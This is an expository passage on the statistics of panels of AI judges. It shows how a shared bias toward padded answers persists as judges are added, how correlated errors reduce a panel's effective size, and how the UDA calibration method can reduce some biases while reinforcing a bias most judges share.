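Suppose judges share a bias of 0.5 points in favor of padded answers, and their individual errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.6. Averaging the scores of n judges reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.6/√n but leaves the 0.5-point bias unchanged.

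| Judges in the panel | Standard deviation of the averaged error | Padded answer wins, no shared bias | Padded answer wins, shared bias of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 50% | 80% |
| 4 | 0.30 | 50% | 95% |
| 9 | 0.20 | 50% | 99% |
| 25 | 0.12 | 50% | nearly 100% |

When judges share a bias, adding more of them makes the biased verdict more consistent, because it removes the random errors that sometimes hid the bias. People could easily mistake the panel's growing agreement for growing reliability.

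In real panels, the judges' errors are also correlated. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of n judges provides as much information as this number of independent ones:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes the panel equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In about half of these unanimous mistakes, the judges answered "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of items. At least some of the shared errors therefore leaned toward the same label.

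*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.206, among ten open models judging pairs from RewardBench. At that correlation, the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not explain the shared errors. On UltraFeedback, judges from the same family did have more similar errors, but the ten judges were still equivalent to only 3.36 independent ones.

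As a panel grows, its effective size approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judges. However many judges are added, the panel is equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent judges if the correlation is 0.391, and fewer than 4.9 if it is 0.206.

A low correlation doesn't rule out a shared bias. In the padding example, the judges' own errors are independent, so the correlation is zero and the nine judges count as nine independent judges. Yet the panel picks the padded answer 99% of the time. Correlation measures how errors vary from item to item, so it misses a bias that adds the same amount on every item. Finding such a bias requires a standard outside the panel, such as counterfactual pairs or reliable human judgments.

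Averaging can still help with biases that differ between judges. In *UDA*, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to adjust each judge's ratings toward the panel's consensus, without any human labels. Before the adjustment, on 100 open-ended prompts, judges rated their own answers anywhere from 21% lower to 56% higher than the other judges did. Afterward, the range was 15% lower to 4% higher. The average correlation with human rankings also rose from 0.65 to 0.81, so much of what the method removed was probably error rather than good judgment.

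Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method could reinforce a bias shared by most of the judges. If nine of ten judges favored padded answers and the tenth had no preference, the adjustment would increase agreement by biasing the tenth toward padding too.
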